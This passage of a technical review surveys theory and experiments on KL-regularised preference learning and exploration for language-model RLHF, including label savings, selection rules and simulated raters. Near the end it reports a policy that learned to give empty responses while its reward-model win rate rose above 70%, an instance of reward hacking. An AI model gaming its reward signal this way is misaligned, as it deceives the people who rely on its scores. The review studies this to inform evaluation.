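Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, assume better data instead. They fit the payoffs of a KL-penalised game by least squares, with no allowance for uncertainty, and output the equilibrium of the fitted game. Their dataset must cover comparisons in which one side plays the true equilibrium policy and the other gives any response, a condition called unilateral coverage. This condition rules out the example, where the data contain no comparison with Z. They cite an earlier proof that learning such games from fixed data requires this kind of coverage in the worst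 case. Under this condition, the gap falls as 1/n, whereas the earlier pessimistic method for the same problem guaranteed only 1/√n.

Unlike in ordinary reward maximisation, the proof has to handle two players who react to each other. An error in the payoffs changes one player's policy, the other player responds, and the responses could reinforce each other. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the terms that involve both players' changes cancel. The remaining error concerns only comparisons with the equilibrium policy. Zhang and colleagues show that the distance between the learned and true equilibria, measured by adding up the differences in probability over both players, is at most 2/β times this error. The gap depends on the square of that distance, which gives the 1/n rate. The bound doesn't depend on how well the data cover the learned policy, a dependence that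 pessimism is normally used to remove.

Unilateral coverage is hard to check because it refers to an equilibrium that the learner doesn't know yet. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, replace the equilibrium in this condition with the reference policy, which is known. They also allow any number of players with separate goals. Converting from the reference back to the equilibrium introduces a factor of exp(1/β) per player.

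| Result for fixed data | What the data must cover | Dependence on β | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Pairs from the reference | exp(8/β)/β³ | 6 × 10³⁷ |
| Chen and Zhang, two players | Any response against the reference | exp(2/β)/β | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any response against the equilibrium policy | 1/β + 1/β³ | 1,010 |

The table leaves out constants and coverage coefficients, and the coefficients can be very large if the data come from the reference and the opponent may give any text. The payoffs in the last row range from −1 to 1. Even so, the pattern is the same as for rewards: theorems that assume less about the data rely more on a strong penalty.

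In games with several players, the fast rate also depends on the players choosing independently. At an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, the reward error in a player's value under the learned policies cancels the same error in the value of its best response. Because finding an exact equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, Chen and Zhang also give an algorithm that needs less computation. It averages the players' joint behaviour over many steps, which makes their choices correlated. The two errors then no longer cancel, and the guarantee returns to 1/√n.

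Zero-sum games are easier to solve. Zhang and colleagues use self-play, in which each copy of the model repeatedly shifts probability towards responses that beat the other's current policy, while the penalty keeps both close to the reference policy. After T steps, the optimisation error is at most about 24/(β√T). Getting this below 0.01 takes about six million steps at β = 1 and 600 million at β = 0.1. These are upper bounds, but removing the uncertainty estimate doesn't make the rest of the computation fast.

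## How much preference data does deliberate exploration save?

Theory doesn't settle whether a learner needs to seek out uncertain responses at the weak penalties developers use, so we need experiments to find out. An online method can save labels by comparing responses from the current model instead of an old one. It can save more through deliberate exploration, which means choosing comparisons whose results it is unsure about, but many experiments measure both gains together.

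### Google DeepMind's experiment

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that the two together cut the number of labels more than tenfold. They start from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. The 200,000 training prompts come from an internal collection covering writing, coding, maths and other topics. For each prompt, the learner submits two responses and receives one choice between them.

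The rater is simulated. A reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, scores both responses, and the simulator draws a choice with the Bradley-Terry probability. The same simulator also provides the win rate, which is its average probability, over 1,000 other prompts, of choosing the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

The experiment compares four algorithms.

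| Algorithm | Compared responses | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two samples from the starting model | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | Two samples from the latest policy | Retraining from the start every 25,600 labels |
| Online | A random two of 16 samples from the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The two of 16 samples with the most uncertain outcome | After every 64 labels |

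All four fit a reward model and then train the policy on pairs of responses. Let p be the reward model's predicted probability that response Y beats Y′. The basic update raises the log-probability of Y with weight p − ½ and lowers that of Y′ with the same weight. Performance under online training with this rule improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but the final win rate was lower.

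Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive constant ε, the "affirmative nudge", to both weights. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, for example, the weights would be +0.35 for Y and −0.25 for Y′ instead of +0.3 and −0.3. This may work because the method draws each token from only the five most likely ones. For random samples of this kind, the nudge raises those five tokens' total probability, which would counteract a drift towards rare tokens. If responses were random draws from the full policy, the nudge would make no difference on average.

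The KL term pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own weights instead of a fixed reference. If each update kept 99% of the old average, the average would trail a steadily moving policy by about 100 updates. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it ends up from the starting model. The term also has the average policy as its first argument, as in forward KL. For these reasons, the limit of exp(1/β) on probability ratios doesn't apply, and neither do the guarantees for greedy sampling that rely on it.

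### How the method chooses a comparison

The exploring version adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each member sums the outputs of a trained network and a fixed random one. Training corrects for the random network's effect on responses like those already compared, but much of that effect remains on unfamiliar responses, so the members disagree about them.

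For each prompt, the method draws 16 responses and considers all 120 pairs. It asks the rater about the pair whose predicted win probability has the largest variance across members. The variance is zero if every member predicts 50%, and 0.16 if half predict 90% and half predict 10%. In the second case, the rater's answer would show which half is right. One prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

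Uncertainty affects only which pair the rater sees. The policy trains on the plain reward estimate, with no bonus for uncertain responses. The rater will therefore rarely see a response that the policy almost never gives. If the policy gives a response once in a thousand samples, it has a 1.6% chance of appearing among the 16 samples. The experiment tests whether a learner can get more information from responses the policy already produces, which is an easier problem than finding the very rare good response in the theoretical examples.

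### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Asghari and colleagues found that information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Periodic and online training both did much better than offline training, and choosing uncertain pairs improved results much further. The paper plots the contributions of online updating, the nudge and uncertainty as curves, but doesn't report how many labels each one saves. Periodic retraining resembles what companies already do, so the saving over that practice is less than tenfold.

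Comparing online training with exploration isolates the effect of seeking uncertainty fairly well. Both use fresh samples, the nudge and nearly the same updates. The exploring version has a more complex output layer for its main reward estimate, but the other algorithms didn't benefit from that layer.

The online version of training differs from the offline version in several ways. It gets fresh responses and the nudge, but it also trains the policy on four times as many pairs per label. Half of its pairs come from a new batch of prompts that need no labels, because the reward model scores the responses. Most of its pairs also match high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, whereas the offline version uses random pairs. Some of the gain that seems to come from fresh samples may therefore come from heavier use of the reward model.

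Using a separate reward model also mattered. The best online method without one that Asghari and colleagues found did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their main online algorithm. Most exploration bonuses for language models, including those of XPO and SELM, modify the DPO loss, so they belong to this weaker group of methods without a separate reward model.

### The projected thousandfold saving

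The paper also projects that a million labels with exploration would match a billion without it. This comes from fitting the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's win rate w after n labels. The constants a and b differ between the methods. Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of n, and the power depends on the ratio of the two values of b. A saving of exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.9, the saving at a million labels would be about 340-fold, so a modest error in the fit changes the answer a great deal.

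The projection for offline training also extends to 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts, and the formula assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If the starting model's answer is already as good as any on 5% of the prompts, no method can exceed 97.5%. Near such a ceiling, a tiny difference in win rate would mean an enormous difference in the number of labels needed. The thousandfold saving therefore depends on a curve that may not hold, whereas the tenfold saving was measured.

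### Earlier evidence for seeking uncertainty

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of how comparisons are chosen more completely, because it never trained the language model. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and only a reward model learned from the labels. At test time, the reward model picked the best of 100 responses. A simulated rater based on Gemini Pro supplied the labels and graded the results.

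The most efficient method was double Thompson sampling. It picks a random member of a ten-member ensemble and takes the response that member scores highest, then repeats this with other random members until it gets a different response to compare. This method needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance reached with 30,000 comparisons between random responses. It also clearly beat the best method without uncertainty estimates, which favoured responses with high predicted rewards.

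Choosing the pair with the largest variance, as the 2026 algorithm does, worked well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept choosing responses that were uncertain but too poor to matter. This problem may be smaller in the 2026 experiment because the 16 candidates come from a policy that improves during training.

### What the early bonuses added

The first tests of bonuses in the DPO loss were smaller. Xie and colleagues tested XPO, and Zhang and colleagues tested SELM, each over three rounds of data collection. In Cen and colleagues' first tests of VPO, a second simulation with 50 responses and linear rewards showed the same pattern as the one with ten responses.

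*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a bonus that shrinks as similar responses accumulate. Almost every long response is new, so the paper's method, COPO, estimates counts from a response's features rather than its exact text. Each time a response appears, COPO draws a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict the list from those features. The best prediction for a response that has appeared m times is the average of its m lists. Because the signs are random, the mean square of that average is about 1/m, and its square root gives a bonus of about 1/√m. After 16 appearances, the bonus is about a quarter of its size after the first.

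The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length. "DPO" means the same iterative training without a bonus, so it also uses fresh samples.

| Method | Model | DPO, round 1 | With bonus, round 1 | DPO, round 3 | With bonus, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 23.3% | 22.1% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 20.5% | 20.5% | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.2% | 34.7% |
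| COPO | Zephyr-7B | 20.5% | 26.4% | 22.2% | 26.9% |
| COPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.9% | 33.7% | 33.2% | 35.5% |

After three rounds, the bonuses of XPO and SELM added about two points or less to win rates. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed alone can move these win rates by three to four points. In one comparison of data use, Zhang and colleagues found that SELM with Zephyr beat iterative DPO even when DPO had twice as much data.

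With or without a bonus, the starting model generates the new responses in the first round, so the bonus can't yet have improved the data. XPO and SELM showed almost no advantage after that round and gained one later, as expected if exploration helps. COPO's advantage was already present after the first round and didn't grow, so much of it must come from the bonus's direct effect on training or from other differences between the runs. With a tenth of the usual bonus, COPO still beat DPO by two points in the first Llama round.

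The DPO and SELM results in Bai and colleagues' table are identical to those in the SELM paper, so they don't provide a second measurement of the baseline. In the last Zephyr round, COPO's responses became about 5% longer and its adjusted win rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus may reward longer answers because they look new.

A simple alternative without an exploration bonus also did well. An earlier model from the pipeline that Xie and colleagues used was trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with XPO's 29.4%, but on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, it scored 23.1% and XPO scored 27.2%. It used four times as many generated responses as XPO.

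### Uncertain pairs can be poor training examples

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that choosing responses by uncertainty can be worse than choosing them at random. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they generated responses from 30 open models, and a selection rule picked two of them. A large language model scored both and supplied the preference. They used each dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model, in percentage points.

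| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Largest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

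Double Thompson sampling picks two responses that might be the best, while the reversed version pairs one that might be the best with one that might be the worst. DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the reversed version or the largest-gap rule beat DPO trained on 60,000 comparisons chosen at random or for their uncertainty.

This seems to contradict the theory, since a comparison with a predictable winner reveals little about the reward. But DPO also uses each pair directly as a training example. When both answers are strong, DPO still pushes one down relative to the other. A pair with a large gap in quality gives a clearer training signal. Finding such pairs doesn't require uncertainty, as the last row shows. The rule there always prefers the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model over that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and needs no labels.

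The separate reward model in the Google DeepMind algorithm avoids this conflict. The rater compares uncertain pairs, which improve the reward model, and the policy trains mostly on pairs with a large predicted gap. Melikidze and colleagues' results for reward models are consistent with this explanation. Uncertain pairs did 1.9 points better than random ones, just below the study's two-point threshold for significance.

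### A negative result

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests active selection in online DPO, where both responses come from the current policy. Its selection rule keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by DPO. The paper trains four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as raters.

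Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than actively selected pairs in 17 of 27 combinations of model, rater and dataset, including all six with a GPT-5 rater. Active selection took about 20 times as long per cycle (181 seconds instead of 9).

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may still prevent occasional collapses. On the harmlessness task with two of the raters, random selection lowered the two-billion-parameter Gemma model's benchmark accuracy by about 10 points on average, while active selection left it almost unchanged. But the evidence is inconsistent. On general instructions with one of those raters, active selection lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 9 points, while random selection raised it slightly. Each average covers only three runs, so a single collapse can determine the result.

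The study is weaker evidence against the methods that measure reward uncertainty. Its rule measures how varied the policy's responses are, and responses to a request for a poem can vary widely even if the reward model scores them all accurately. The preference for large gaps was also tested on candidates that differed less in quality than those in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which came from 30 models, some much better than others.

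### Simulated raters and unfamiliar prompts

A model supplied the labels in all of these language-model experiments, so a method can do well by learning that model's mistakes, as in the earlier experiments with gold reward models. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a policy ended up giving only empty responses on a sample of 16 prompts, while its win rate according to the reward model that trained it rose above 70%. The Google DeepMind simulator is much stronger than that reward model, but it also supplies both the training labels and the evaluation.

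Simulated choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the same model the learner fits. Real raters can differ systematically, or become less reliable when two answers are hard to compare. If the most uncertain pairs are also the hardest for people to compare, human labels on them could be less informative than simulated ones. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator agreed with about 75% of recorded human choices, so success with it doesn't establish how much exploration would reduce human labelling.

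The methods reduce the number of labels needed, but not the computation. The 2026 algorithm generates 16 responses for every comparison, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* generates 30. This is worthwhile when experts have to judge long answers, but not when a cheap model can label everything. None of the trained policies had more than nine billion parameters, so the savings for much larger models are also unknown.

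Evidence on unfamiliar prompts is limited. Asghari and colleagues tested on new prompts from the same collection as the training prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used four separate benchmarks. Its reversed Thompson sampling beat random selection by 18 points on AlpacaEval 2, 9 on TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods), 3 on school maths and 2 on following precise instructions. SELM and COPO gained even less outside chat, with average scores on six academic benchmarks 0.2 to 1.5 points above DPO's after three rounds.
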